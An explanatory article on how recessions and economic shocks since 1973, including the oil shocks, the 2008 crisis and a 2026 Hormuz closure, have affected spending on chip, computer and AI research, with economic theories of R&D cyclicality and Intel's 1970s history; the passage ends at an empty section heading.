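# What recessions and economic shocks have done to computing research

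## What is computing research investment, and how does a downturn reach it?

Computing research investment is the money that companies, governments, investors and donors spend on finding out how to make better chips, computers and software, including artificial intelligence (AI). Since 1973 the field has been through two oil shocks, several recessions, a collapse in internet share prices, a banking crisis, a pandemic and, in 2026, a war that closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Laboratories lost money and staff in some of these downturns but were barely affected by others. The effect depended largely on who was paying for the research and where that payer's money came from.

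### Research, factories and public budgets

The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, a handbook for collecting research statistics, gives the standard definition of research and development (R&D) as creative and systematic work that adds to the stock of knowledge and finds new applications for it. The work must be novel, uncertain in its outcome, planned and budgeted, and reproducible. An engineer who takes apart a rival's chip to copy it is not doing R&D. The manual divides R&D into basic research, which has no application in view, applied research, which has a practical aim, and experimental development, which turns knowledge into new or better products and processes. Development takes most of the money in the United States. Of the $937 billion spent on R&D there in 2023, $625 billion went to development and $138 billion to basic research, according to *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*,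 a release from NCSES, the US government's science statistics office.

The chipmaker Intel, for example, spent $15.2 billion on R&D in 2021, partly to regain the lead in new generations of chip manufacturing technology, according to IC Insights' market research bulletin *Industry R&D Spending To Rise 9% After Hitting Record in 2021* (2022).

Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived physical things, such as the factory where Intel makes the chips. In *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004), a National Research Council symposium record, the economist Kenneth Flamm put the price of a mid-sized chip factory at 1.5 to 2 billion dollars or more, with little resale value if the owner wanted to leave the business. Companies subtract a factory's cost from profits over many years, but in most rich countries they must subtract research spending in the year they pay for it, so cutting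 research improves this year's profit at once. In AI, the category can depend on whether a company buys or rents its chips, since buying them counts as capital expenditure while renting the same chips for an experiment is usually recorded as research.

A public science budget is the money a government sets aside for research. It might fund a US National Science Foundation grant that pays a university group to study machine learning. Because the budget is a source of money rather than a separate kind of work, the same dollar appears in the R&D statistics once the university spends it.

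Reports of falling "technology investment" often combine all of these, but they don't always fall together. A chipmaker can cancel a factory and keep all its researchers, and a government can cut research grants while companies are building rapidly.

### Recessions and macro shocks

In the United States, a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, decides what counts as a recession. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* describes a recession as a significant decline in activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. The committee weighs depth, spread and duration together. It counted the collapse of 2020, which lasted only two months, because the fall was so deep. It also counted the 2001 downturn, which did not meet the press's rule of thumb that output must shrink for two quarters in a row.

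A recession in this sense ends when economic activity stops falling, even if it is still low. The 2007–09 recession ended in June 2009, but US payroll employment did not pass its old peak until May 2014. Research budgets can also stay low for years after a recession is officially over. The committee has announced turning points 4 to 21 months after they occurred.

A macro shock is a sudden economy-wide change, such as a jump in the oil price, a market crash, a credit crisis or a steep rise in interest rates. It may or may not bring a recession. In May 2026, the World Bank's *Strait of Hormuz disruption sends oil prices surging* called that year's shock the largest oil market shock in history. Yet the International Monetary Fund (IMF) still expected the world economy to grow by 3 percent in 2026, down from 3.5 percent the year before, according to the South China Morning Post's *IMF sees world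 economy growing just 3% this year amid Iran war* (2026). In August, the IMF's head said the world economy was so far resisting the shock, with the construction of AI data centres offsetting part of the damage, according to Fitzgerald's *Global economy so far resisting Iran war energy shock, IMF chief says* (2026). The Gulf has fared far worse, with double-digit declines forecast for several oil producers in IANS's *IMF sees Gulf economies shrink in 2026 as Hormuz closure bites* (2026). In the United States, the latest recession listed in NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* is still the one in 2020.

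Where the table gives months, they run from the peak to the trough of a US recession.

| Dates | Event | Kind of shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–74 | First oil shock | Energy: a steep jump in the price of oil |
| 1979 | Second oil shock | Energy: another jump before the first had worn off |
| January–July 1980 and July 1981–November 1982 | Two recessions close together | Interest rates: the US central bank raised them steeply against inflation |
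| July 1990–March 1991 | Gulf War recession | Energy and credit: oil rose after Iraq invaded Kuwait, while banks lent less |
| March–November 2001 | Dot-com bust | Share prices: the market for internet companies collapsed |
| December 2007–June 2009 | Global financial crisis | Credit: banks stopped lending, and demand fell with it |
| February–April 2020 | Covid-19 pandemic | Health: businesses shut within weeks |
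| 2022 | Rate rises after the pandemic | Interest rates: central banks raised them steeply against inflation |
| From the end of February 2026 | Iran war and Hormuz closure | Energy: oil, gas and helium exports from the Gulf stopped or shrank |

Economists call spending procyclical if it rises and falls with the economy, countercyclical if it moves the other way, and acyclical if it does neither.

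### Five routes from the economy to the laboratory

Businesses pay for about three quarters of American R&D. NCSES estimates the 2024 total at $792 billion in inflation-adjusted 2017 dollars, with $592 billion from business, $148 billion from the federal government, and about $52 billion from universities, state and local governments and nonprofit organisations.

Established companies pay for research mostly out of cash flow, the money left from sales after running costs. *The Financing of Research and Development* (Hall, 2002) explains that they seldom use outside money because investors cannot easily tell a good research project from a bad one, and a company that explained enough to convince them would give the idea away to competitors. So when customers put off buying computers, chip sales fall and chipmakers have less cash for the next research budget. The swing is unusually wide in the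 chip industry. Flamm told the National Research Council symposium that chips go out of date too fast to be stored, so makers have to sell what they have. A factory ordered in a boom takes one or two years to build and may open just as demand fades.

But half or more of the research budget goes to the pay of scientists and engineers, Hall notes, and they take their knowledge with them when they leave. Companies therefore try to keep research spending steady. The economist Lanier Benkard, another speaker at the symposium, had measured how fast know-how can fade in aircraft production and found that Lockheed lost about 4 percent of its accumulated experience a month. That figure is for factory skill, not research, but it gives an idea of how much knowledge a company can lose through layoffs.

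Young companies have little cash flow, so they rely on selling new shares and on venture capital, which is money that specialised funds put into start-ups in return for a stake. *Financing innovation and growth* (Brown, Fazzari and Petersen, 2009) found that both cash flow and share issues affected research spending at young American high-tech firms, but not at mature ones. Venture funds get their money from pension funds, endowments and other large investors, which commit less to the next fund when share prices fall. Fund managers also can no longer count on selling their existing companies, so they hold back cash to keep those companies alive, which leaves less for new start-ups. *How Resilient is Venture-Backed Innovation?* (Howell, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) found that early-stage deals drop by about 30 percent on average in US recessions, while late-stage deals hardly change. The drop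 can happen fast. In the four months after early March 2020, weekly early-stage deals were 34 percent lower than in the previous five months. An oil shock can reach AI companies in a similar way, because Gulf states invest oil income in them, as Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) describes.

Debt affects research less directly. Banks prefer to lend against buildings and machines, which they can seize and sell, rather than unfinished research, so a credit crisis first hits the construction of factories and data centres. It reaches research through old loans. A company whose bonds fall due in a bad year must either renew them at a high interest rate or repay them with cash from other budgets. A firm faces a credit constraint when it cannot raise money even for a project that would pay off. Mezzanotti and Simcoe (2023), in *Research and/or Development?*, followed large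 US companies through 2008 and found that those with more debt coming due, relative to their cash, made larger cuts in R&D. Nearly all of the cuts were to basic and applied research. Development spending stayed roughly the same, perhaps because companies feared falling behind rivals on the next product.

A recession gives governments reasons both to cut research spending and to raise it. Tax income falls and unemployment payments rise, so finance ministries look for savings, and research is tempting to cut because few voters would soon notice. But a government may also spend more to support the economy and replace research that companies have dropped. Pellens, Peters and colleagues (2024), in *Public R&D investment in economic crises*, examined 29 OECD countries from 1995 to 2019. On average, public research spending was procyclical, meaning it rose and fell with the economy. In recessions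 the average became acyclical, meaning it no longer followed the economy, but the leading innovators raised their spending and the other countries did not. A fall in tax revenue is slow to affect research because it has to pass through a budget, an agency and a round of grants, and many grants run for several years, so cuts can come after the crisis has ended. Government research allocations in OECD countries fell by 4.1 percent in 2024, which the OECD links to the end of pandemic stimulus packages.

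Philanthropy depends on donors' wealth, much of which is in shares. A foundation that gives away a fixed fraction of its endowment each year has less to give after a crash. It usually honours the grants it has already promised, so new applicants bear most of the cut. Where a donor's fortune sits in one company, that company's share price can matter more than the state of the economy. National figures offer some evidence that philanthropic funding can move independently of the economy. According to NCSES, research funding from American nonprofits fell in five of the ten years from 2015 to 2024, in constant dollars, although total research spending rose in all ten. Of those five years, only 2020 included a recession.

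### Why research intensity misleads in a slump

Industry reports often give research spending as a share of sales, known as research intensity. For countries, it is measured as a share of national output; the European Union aimed to reach 3 percent by 2020. The measure is useful for comparing companies of different sizes, but it can be misleading in a downturn. If sales fall faster than research spending, research intensity rises even though spending has fallen.

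The chip industry in 2019 is a clean case. Revenue from memory chips fell by a third, and total chip sales fell by 12 percent. Research spending fell by 1 percent. Suppose that sales in 2018 were 100. Research spending was then 13.0, a ratio of 13.0 percent. A year later sales were 88 and research spending was 12.87:

12.87 ÷ 88 = 14.6 percent

Semiconductor Digest printed that ratio for 2019, and IC Insights later revised it up to 15.1 percent. Chipmakers trimmed their research spending that year, but the ratio rose because sales fell by a larger percentage. Anyone who saw only the ratio would think research spending had increased. The ratio also misleads in booms. In 2021, chip companies raised research spending by 13 percent, to a record 71.4 billion dollars, but the ratio dropped from 14.5 to 13.1 percent because sales grew even faster.

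Amounts in constant dollars are the safer guide, provided the reader knows which organizations they cover. The chip figures cover companies that design or make chips. They exclude makers of production equipment, universities, government laboratories and research consortia, so a cut in any of those places would not appear in them.

### Three claims, and the trouble with timing

People who worry about the effect of shocks on computing, or hope for it, tend to rely on one of three claims. The first is that a shock delays the frontier, meaning the most advanced chips, computers or AI systems of the day. The findings on 2008 make this plausible, since companies under financial pressure cut long-range work and had fewer well-cited patents three to five years later. The second is that shocks leave the frontier to fewer companies and countries. Young firms depend more on outside money, and the leading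 countries protect public research better, but neither fact proves that weaker firms and countries drop out for good. The third is that a shock changes the mix of safety work, the research and engineering meant to keep computer systems secure, reliable and, for AI, in line with what people intend. This will happen if different funders support different kinds of safety work and the shock hits one of them.

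All three are claims about causes, and a budget that falls during a recession may have fallen for some other reason. The AI winters, periods of reduced funding for and interest in AI that writers usually date to 1974–1980 and to the years after 1987, overlapped with economic trouble, but also with technical disappointment and political decisions about what research was for. The dot-com bust is harder to untangle because the technology sector's own collapse helped bring on the recession. Measured spending can also fall without any cut to research. In 2023 some American companies removed spending that did not meet the definition of R&D from their survey answers, and NCSES warns that this lowered the measured total by a meaningful amount.

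Hall describes the experiment that would settle the matter, which is to give some companies extra cash for reasons unrelated to their business and see whether they spend it on research. Nobody can run this experiment on an economy. Ordinary data are hard to interpret because falling sales both reduce the cash that pays for research and suggest that the resulting product will find fewer buyers, so a company might cut research even if it had plenty of cash.

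Researchers get around this by looking for companies that a shock hit unequally for accidental reasons. Mezzanotti and Simcoe used debts that companies had taken on before the crisis and happened to mature in 2008, and checked that the exposed firms' research had not already been on a different path. Howell and colleagues compared industries. If start-ups had lost funding because there were fewer good opportunities, the industries most sensitive to recessions should have lost the most, but the declines were surprisingly even. This suggests that a shortage of capital was the main cause, though it does not rule out a lack of opportunities. Earlier shocks offer few comparisons of this kind, so researchers have to rely more on the order of events. For example, the oil embargo cannot have caused a cut that a government decided on before October 1973.

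## Does research spending fall in recessions, and why?

American companies usually keep increasing their research spending during a recession, but more slowly than before. NCSES's *National Patterns of R&D Resources* (2025) lists annual US business funding for research since 1953, in constant dollars, and NCSES has since extended the series to 2024. Over that period, business funding grew by about 5 percent a year on average and fell in only eight years.

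### Eight falls since 1953

The table covers those eight years, plus 2019 and 2020 for comparison. The figures for chip companies worldwide come from IC Insights, whose data begin in the 1980s.

| Year | US business-funded research, constant dollars | World chip research | US recession during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | −0.9% | no figure | until November |
| 1971 | −1.4% | no figure | none |
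| 1975 | −2.7% | no figure | until March |
| 1993 | −2.0% | no fall | none |
| 2001 | −0.9% | −10% | March to November |
| 2002 | −5.6% | −1% | none |
| 2009 | −5.0% | −10% | until June |
| 2010 | −0.6% | no fall | none |
| 2019 | +11.2% | −1% | none |
| 2020 | +6.5% | about +5% | February to April |

The United States has had eleven recessions since 1953, and business funding for research kept growing through seven of them. It grew by 6 to 9 percent a year from 1980 to 1982, despite two recessions and very high interest rates. In 2020 it grew by 6.5 percent while the economy shrank by 2 percent.

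Half of the falls came in years when the economy was already growing again. Three of these, in 1971, 2002 and 2010, directly followed a recession year. The fourth, in 1993, came two years after a recession had ended, so its link to the recession is weaker. Looking only at the official recession months would miss much of the damage, including the largest fall, in 2002. After the two deepest falls, business funding did not pass its 2000 level until 2006, or its 2008 level until 2012.

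Companies do some of their research under federal contract, so a drop in the research they carry out during a recession may come from a government cut rather than their own response to the downturn. In 2002 the research that companies carried out fell by 3.9 percent before adjusting for inflation, the largest drop since the survey began, according to the National Science Foundation's *Largest Single-Year Decline in U.S. Industrial R&D Expenditures Reported for 2002*. Adjusted for inflation, the 1970 drop was larger, at 6.3 percent. Companies did $5.9 billion less research that year than in 1969, in 2017 dollars, but lower federal funding accounted for $5.5 billion of the difference.

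The National Science Foundation also counted 1987 among the years when company funding fell, but revised figures show a rise of 0.1 percent, so 1987 is best treated as flat. The foundation warned that only about 2 percent of US companies do any research, so the choice of companies to survey can affect the change from one year to the next. Falls of less than 1 percent, as in 1970, 2001 and 2010, may therefore be noise, but larger falls are less likely to be. Barlevy (2005), in *Why Don't Recessions Encourage More R&D Spending?*, compared constant-dollar spending with the number of scientists and engineers in private industry from 1954 to 2002. The two moved closely together, so the amount of research falls when spending does.

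The US series has not fallen since 2010. It rose by less than 1 percent in 2023, the smallest increase in a decade, but respondents answered the survey more strictly that year, so actual growth was probably higher. NCSES estimates that business funding rose by another 3 percent in 2024.

### Chip companies make deeper cuts

Worldwide spending on chip research has fallen in only four of the years since the 1980s, but two of those falls reached 10 percent. American business as a whole cut its research spending by less than 1 percent in 2001 and by 5 percent in 2009. The chip figures appear not to be adjusted for inflation, so the real cuts were probably a little larger.

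Chip research spending seems to follow chip sales more than the wider economy. In 2019 there was no American recession, but chip sales and research spending both fell. In 2020 there was a recession, but IC Insights reports that chip revenue grew by 11 percent. Its *Industry R&D Spending To Rise 4% After Hitting Record in 2020* (2021) puts the rise in research spending at 5 percent. Companies were still cautious in 2020, since they raised research spending by much less than their revenue grew.

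The small changes in this series deserve little weight. In January 2021, IC Insights put the industry's 2020 research spending at $68.4 billion and reported that Intel had cut its own by 4 percent. By May 2022, IC Insights' figures implied an industry total of about $63 billion for 2020 and showed a 1 percent increase at Intel. A revision of that size could easily erase the 1 percent falls of 2002 and 2019, but not the 10 percent falls.

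The research company TechInsights, which now publishes the same annual report, put world spending on chip research at $98.8 billion in 2023, or 17.7 percent of sales, according to DIGITIMES's *TechInsights* (2024). This is far above the $80.5 billion that IC Insights had forecast for 2022. Because 2023 was a poor year for chip sales, some of the gap probably reflects differences in how the two firms count. TechSpot reported that the 20 largest chip companies spent nearly $99 billion on research in 2024, 17 percent more than the year before.

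The Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chip industry's trade group, reports a steadier record in its *2025 Factbook* (2025). It says that US chip companies spent $70.0 billion on research in 2024 and that their research spending tends to stay high whatever happens to sales, whereas capital expenditure declined from 2001 to 2003 and fell sharply in 2009. This difference is plausible, but some of the evidence for it is weak. The association attributes an "increase" in research in 2001 and 2002 to the industry's commitment to future technology, but the figure that rose was research as a share of sales, and sales had collapsed. Elsewhere in the book, it says only that research and capital spending did not fall as fast as sales. The association also lobbies for public research money, which gives it a reason to present its members as committed investors.

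### Why research ought to rise in a slump

One long-standing theory predicts that research spending should rise in recessions, the opposite of this record. It goes back to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who thought recessions help an economy reorganize itself to be more efficient. The modern version, called the opportunity-cost argument, is that research takes people away from production, so a company should do it when production is worth least.

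Suppose that an engineer can spend a year either on production or on research. Production is worth 100 to the company in a boom but only 60 in a slump, when customers are buying less. Research is worth 80 in either year, because its results will be on sale long after the slump has ended. In the boom, moving the engineer to research would cost the company 20. In the slump it would gain 20. Over one boom year and one slump year, the choices compare like this:

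- production in the boom, research in the slump: 100 + 80 = 180
- production in both years: 100 + 60 = 160
- research in the boom, production in the slump: 80 + 60 = 140

The argument depends on research being as productive in a slump as at other times, which has some support. Barlevy cites work by the economist Zvi Griliches, who found that a given amount of research leads to about as many patents in recessions as in other years. The shift could also happen between companies. When an established manufacturer lays people off, a new company with a product to develop can hire them. They need not all be scientists, since about 40 percent of research wages go to support staff.

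Companies seem to do more retraining, retooling and reorganisation in recessions, according to studies that Barlevy discusses. Managers evidently recognise that such work disrupts less production when business is slow, so something about research must be different.

### Two ways the argument can fail

One difference is that rivals can copy research. Competitors learn nothing when a company installs a better machine that anybody can buy, but when it patents an invention, it has to publish a description they can use to develop something similar or better. The company may have only a few years to profit before they catch up. If those years fall in a slump, it will have missed most of the profit by the time customers return.

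In the example, suppose copying cuts the value of research in the slump from 80 to 48. Production is still worth 60, so the engineer should stay in production, and there is no longer a reason to move research into the slump.

These numbers do not yet explain why research would be higher in booms, because research at 80 is also worth less than production at 100. Research would be higher in booms if the value of a project fell further in a slump than the value of production. For example, a project worth 110 in a boom and 50 in a slump would be worth more than production in the boom and less in the slump. This could happen if managers expect the slump to last through the few years before rivals catch up.

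Barlevy points out that inventors tend to apply for patents soon after a discovery, and that a company planning to reveal its ideas at once has a reason to do the research in a boom. Some economic models instead predict that companies will do research in a slump and keep the results secret until sales recover, but waiting is risky if a rival might patent the same idea first.

The other difference is that a company has to pay for research long before the research earns anything. The engineer's salary is due every month, and the 80 may arrive in three years, while production brings in 60 now. A company with cash or a willing lender can wait for the 80, but a company with neither has to take the 60, even though it knows research is worth more.

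Aghion, Askenazy and colleagues (2008), in *Credit constraints and the cyclicality of R&D investment*, turned this into a simple model. A company's research cannot exceed a multiple of its current profit:

research ≤ μ × current profit

The multiple μ reflects how much lenders will lend against this year's earnings. A company with a μ of 1 and a profit of 100 in a boom can spend up to 100 on research. If it wants to spend only 60, it spends 60. If its profit falls to 40 in a slump, it can spend only 40. When profit recovers to 100, research returns to 60 but rises no further. The model therefore predicts that a bad year reduces research spending, but a very good year does not raise it by the same amount.

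The two explanations lead to different policies. If companies lack cash, cheaper loans in a recession would help. If they fear that rivals will copy their work in a weak market, cheaper loans would do little, and the government would have to make research itself more rewarding. Barlevy suggests that subsidies during recessions might do this, but warns that companies could take the money without making a serious effort.

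### Do companies with plenty of cash keep going?

One way to test the explanations is to look at companies with plenty of cash. If a shortage of cash is the only thing that stops companies from shifting research into recessions, these companies should do more research during them.

Barlevy looked for this in the accounts of US listed companies. He selected companies with at least $50 million in cash and, separately, those with a net worth of at least $150 million, both in 1996 dollars. Each group was roughly the top third of the sample. He tracked the average growth of their research spending through the recessions between 1954 and 2002.

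Research growth at the well-off companies dipped even more in recessions than it did in the aggregate. It slowed during the two recessions of the early 1980s, although American business research as a whole kept growing at the same rate as before. Barlevy concludes that credit problems cannot fully explain the pattern. Because he worked with growth rates, his result does not necessarily mean that these companies spent less on research than the year before.

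The finding matters for the national totals because large companies do most of the research. Between 1957 and 1998, firms with at least 5,000 employees accounted for 81 percent of the research that American industry both paid for and performed. But a company with $50 million in cash can still be under financial pressure if, for instance, it must soon repay a much larger loan. Mezzanotti and Simcoe's work on 2008 suggests that such repayments matter a good deal. Aghion and colleagues also object that, in the 2007 journal version of Barlevy's study, cash flow in the current year made no difference to how a company's research responded to the cycle, but cash flow in earlier years did.

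Their own test used about 13,000 French firms from 1993 to 2004. The median firm had around 30 employees, and every firm had invested in research at least once. The test relied on missed payments to suppliers, which French banks must report to the Banque de France within four business days. The Banque de France then informs all commercial banks. About 7 percent of the firms missed a payment in any one year. In the following year they were less likely to get a new bank loan, and the loans they did get were smaller. A missed payment was therefore a reasonable sign that a firm had trouble borrowing.

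Aghion and colleagues then examined how the research share of each firm's total investment changed with its sales. In firms that had paid their suppliers on time, a 10 percent drop in sales went with a rise of 0.2 percentage points in the research share, about 4 percent of its usual level. The opportunity-cost argument predicts this countercyclical pattern. In firms that had recently missed a payment, the share fell by about 0.25 points with the same drop in sales. Their research share did not rise to match when sales were strong, which fits the lopsided pattern in the model.

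The results stayed the same when the economists kept only firms that were still in the sample four years later, which suggests that missed payments were not just a sign of badly run firms about to fail. The effect also appeared only where borrowing should matter most, in industries that depend heavily on outside finance or own few buildings and machines that a bank could seize.

The evidence for the other half of the result, that research rises in slumps when firms can borrow, is weaker. A firm's sales can affect its investment, but its investment can also affect its sales. Aghion and colleagues therefore used changes in sales that came from exchange rates and from economic growth in the countries each firm exported to, which no single firm controls. With this method, the rise in research among firms with good credit was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, while the effect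 of missed payments became stronger.

Shares of investment can also mislead. Companies buy far fewer machines in a slump, so the research share can rise without any extra research, much as research intensity rises when sales collapse. The working paper argues that the main results hold for the amount of research too. The published version, *Credit constraints and the cyclicality of R&D investment evidence from France* (Berman, Aghion and colleagues, 2012), goes further and describes research investment itself as countercyclical in firms without credit constraints. It reports that this investment "plummets" in recessions in firms with tight constraints. Both versions cover only the research that accounting rules allow a firm to treat as an investment. This leaves out much of researchers' pay, which is the steadiest part of the budget, so "plummets" probably exaggerates the loss of actual research.

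The French and American results conflict less than they seem to. Barlevy studied large companies listed on the stock market, while a typical firm in the French study employed 30 people. Credit can be the main problem for small firms without being the main reason national research spending slows, since small firms account for little of that spending.

Sedgley, Burger and Tan (2018), in *The Symmetry and Cyclicality of R&D Spending in Advanced Economies*, studied national totals for 22 countries between 1982 and 2011. Business research spending rose and fell with the economy, even after they allowed for the amount of credit going to companies. Unlike research in the French firms, it responded about equally to good and bad years. Credit conditions seemed to matter more in downturns, but this result came mainly from the recession after 2007. The economists conclude that credit is part of the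 explanation and that companies must also have other reasons to do more research in good times. However, a country's total lending is a crude measure, because it can stay steady while banks turn away the small technology firms that need credit.

### Products that go out of date

If the timing of sales is the other reason, it should matter most in industries where products have short lives. In *An Empirical Examination of the Procyclicality of R&D Investment and Innovation*, Fabrizio and Tsolmon (2014) compared industries and found that research spending was more procyclical where products became obsolete faster. Innovation, meaning the inventions that research produces, was more procyclical where patents and other legal protections were weak, which made imitation a greater threat.

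These findings concern different decisions, though people often merge them into a single claim about copying. How quickly products become outdated was linked to how much companies spent, while the threat of imitation was linked to when inventions appeared. A company worried about imitators might keep its laboratory running through a recession but hold back the results, which would lower the innovation figures without any cut in spending.

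Chips date quickly. A processor released during a slump may already have a better competitor by the time customers start buying again. Chipmakers therefore have more reason than most companies to aim new products at a strong market, which could help explain why chip research fell by 10 percent in 2001 and 2009. But a collapse in chip sales also takes away the cash that pays for research, which could cause the same falls, so industry totals cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

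### Why uncertainty can protect research

Companies have several reasons to cut research in a recession, yet they cut it much less than they cut spending on buildings and machines. In *R&D Uncertainty and Cycles*, Crouzet and Eberly (2026) used US data going back to 1950, removed the long-term trend from each series, and calculated the correlation between investment and the economy (1 means they move together perfectly, 0 means no relation). The correlation was 0.73 for equipment and buildings and 0.45 for research. Among listed companies, it was 0.68 and 0.44.

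Part of the explanation, they suggest, is uncertainty, which tends to rise in recessions. A chipmaker considering a new factory does not know what construction, labour or loans will cost next year, but it will find out whether or not it starts building. Waiting is therefore useful, and it becomes more useful as uncertainty rises. If the same company has an idea for a new kind of transistor, waiting will not show whether the idea works, because someone has to make and test the transistor to find out.

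The model behind this argument concerns a project with a known payoff, V, and an uncertain remaining cost. The company spends money step by step, learns from each step how much more the project will need, and can stop at any time. In the simplest case, where all the information comes from doing the work and money later is as good as money now, the company should go ahead as long as the expected remaining cost is below

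V × (1 + σ²/2)

where σ measures how uncertain the cost is. If the payoff is 10 and there is no uncertainty, the company should accept an expected cost of up to 10. If σ is 0.4, the limit goes up to 10.8, and if σ is 0.6, it goes up to 11.8. It may seem odd to start a project that will cost more than it earns on average. But the company will not have to pay the average. If early results are bad it can stop, and if they are good it can finish for less than it expected. Greater uncertainty makes the good outcomes better, while the option to stop limits the bad ones.

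For a project like the factory, where costs change whether or not the company invests, more uncertainty leads to delay instead. Most real projects are a mixture of the two. A chipmaker that builds a pilot production line, for example, learns about its process but is also exposed to changes in equipment prices.

Crouzet and Eberly show that uncertainty could explain why research stays steady, but they do not test whether it does. Budgets would also stay steady if, as Hall argues, companies are reluctant to lose trained researchers. Crouzet and Eberly also discuss an explanation by the economist Nicholas Bloom, that companies find it costly to change their research plans, so they put off changes when the future is unclear. Bloom's explanation has the advantage of predicting that research will fall late in a recession or after it, as it did in 1971, 2002 and 2010. Crouzet and Eberly can largely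 rule out the possibility that research stays steady because some companies take it up as others drop it, since most of the movement over the business cycle among listed companies came from changes inside each company.

### A rich chipmaker and a start-up

The explanations differ most clearly in their predictions for large chipmakers with plenty of cash and for start-ups that have no sales yet and depend on investors.

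| Explanation | Cash-rich chipmaker in a slump | Start-up in a slump |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity cost | Moves engineers from production to research | Has no production to give up, but can hire laid-off engineers |
| Credit constraint | Carries on, or even does more | Cuts research when investors stop paying |
| Copying and short product lives | Slows research so that products reach a stronger market | Would gain from waiting, but cannot pay its staff meanwhile |
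| Uncertainty | Postpones factories and keeps exploratory research going | Finds cheap experiments more attractive, if someone will fund them |

Barlevy found that companies with money slowed their research in recessions. This is evidence against the simple opportunity-cost prediction for the chipmaker, and against a version of the credit explanation in which rich companies would do more. The timing of sales and the value of learning have opposite effects on the chipmaker's research. Research spending usually grows more slowly in recessions and occasionally falls, as we would expect if both were at work.

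Research spending can differ widely between companies in the same downturn. Intel cut its research spending by 1 percent in 2019 and raised it by only 1 percent in 2020, during the pandemic, according to IC Insights. That same year, Samsung raised its spending by 23 percent and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC by 26 percent. Samsung was trying to catch up with TSMC in the most advanced manufacturing, which suggests that for the largest chipmakers, competition with a particular rival can matter more than the state of the economy.

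For the start-up, the evidence suggests that research falls mainly because money is short. In the French results, research suffered most in firms that could not borrow and had few assets to pledge to a bank. Sedgley and colleagues cite a similar finding by Kabukcuoglu (2017) for the recession after 2007, when research was more procyclical in high-tech firms without a bond rating than in those with one. Two other reasons a large company might cut research, protecting current production and timing its products to the market, hardly apply to a start-up with nothing on sale.

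Two recessions of the same depth could also hurt research at different firms, depending on the kind of shock. A stock market crash mainly threatens young firms that fund themselves by selling shares, while a credit crisis mainly threatens mature firms with large loans to repay.

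## What did the oil shocks of the 1970s do to chip and computer research?

An oil shock moves money from most of the economy to oil sellers. In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut off shipments to much of the West and prices jumped, as they did again in 1979. The price of crude oil rose from $2.80 a barrel to about $28 over the decade, according to Schlumberger's *1979 Annual Report*. Chipmakers lost sales in the recession that followed the first jump. Meanwhile oil companies had more cash than they could easily use, and governments wanted alternatives to oil. Some of that money went into chips, supercomputers and AI research.

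### The chip slump of 1974–75

World chip sales grew a hundredfold between 1957 and 1979, or about 23 percent a year, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Trends in the Semiconductor Industry*. Sales first fell in 1975, by a double-digit percentage, which the museum attributes to the recession caused by the oil crisis. The industry had been through earlier downturns, such as one in 1970–71, but Intel found this one deeper and more persistent.

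Intel's slump began in the second half of 1974, more than half a year after the embargo. Intel told its shareholders that demand for memory chips, its main product, was very strong in the first half of that year but fell in each of the last two quarters. Sales for the full year still doubled, from $66 million in 1973 to $134 million. In 1975 sales rose by only 1.7 percent, to $136.8 million, and profit fell by 17.7 percent, to $16.3 million, according to Intel's report for that year. Even so, Intel did better than the world market as a whole.

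Hoarding made the fall in orders steeper. Chips had been scarce into early 1974, so customers had built up large stocks. Once chips were easy to get again, customers had little reason to hold stock that was expensive to finance and losing value as prices fell. Suppose a computer maker uses 100 chips a month and has 300 in stock. Its sales weaken, so it now needs only 90 a month and decides to keep only 90 in stock. If it uses up the other 210 over six months, it takes 35 a month from stock and orders only 55. Its chip use has fallen by 10 percent, but its orders have fallen by 45 percent. When the surplus runs out, its orders go back up to 90 a month even if the economy hasn't improved.

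By the end of 1975, Intel thought its customers had used up most of their surplus. Its revenue rose 65.2 percent in 1976, to $226.0 million. Intel said the growth was helped by the economic recovery and by customers who had started stockpiling again because they feared another shortage.

The oil price was probably one of several causes of the slump. Hutcheson (2026), in *Cyclical History of the Semiconductor Industry*, counts 14 chip downturns since 1963 and argues that a change in demand always sets them off. Peaks in the oil price and weak economies have triggered downturns, but wars seldom have. Hutcheson finds only a poor correlation between downturns and earlier overspending on factories, which many people in the industry blame for slumps. Intel's explanation in 1974 was that supply had caught up with demand, the world economy was slowing, and customers were using up their existing stocks.

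There is less evidence about research. American business as a whole cut its research funding in 1975, but the figures for chip companies do not go back that far. New products are a rough substitute for those figures, although a chip that went on sale in 1974 was mostly developed with money spent before the slump.

Chip development shows no obvious gap around the oil shocks. Intel released the 8080, an early microprocessor (a computer's central processor on a single chip), in 1974, and Motorola's 6800 and Zilog's Z80 also appeared in the mid-1970s. Japanese companies had finished developing 4-kilobit DRAM memory chips and were about to start on 16-kilobit ones.

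Intel's microcomputer chips kept selling while its memory business shrank. Tech Insider's *Intel's designs on the microcomputer market* (December 1976) quotes an analyst who expected Intel to sell $64 million of microprocessors and related parts that year, up 80 percent on 1975. This implies sales of about $36 million in 1975, a quarter of the company's revenue. Research that Intel had funded before the downturn was now supporting the company through it. Intel also had a strong reason to keep developing new processors, because rivals had copied the 8080 and cut its share of the market from 80 percent to between 50 and 60 percent in two years.

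### Why the second shock looked different

When the oil price jumped again in 1979, the chip industry had too few factories. Demand for microcomputer parts was far higher than most companies had forecast, and Intel spent $97 million on buildings and equipment that year. The slump came in 1980, when the economy was sluggish and factories worldwide had expanded at the same time. Prices fell faster than Intel could cut its costs, although it was still shipping record quantities.

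The weakness lasted longer than in the 1970s. In 1982 Intel mistook a brief improvement for the recovery, so it hired more people and opened two facilities it had been holding back. Orders then weakened again.

Research held up much better in the early 1980s, when US business funding for it kept growing through both recessions. Intel described 1982 as another heavy year for new products, including a 128-kilobit EPROM, a memory chip that keeps its contents when the power is off. It expected new products to lead any recovery, so it released them during the slump instead of saving them for a stronger market.

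Intel could also afford to carry on. It had no long-term debt and had cut its short-term debt to $19 million in 1979, so the very high interest rates of the next few years did it little direct harm. Those rates contributed more to the recessions of 1980–82 than the oil price did, although central banks raised them partly because expensive oil was adding to inflation. The oil shock seems to have had little direct effect on chip research after 1979.

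### Japan's turn to electronics

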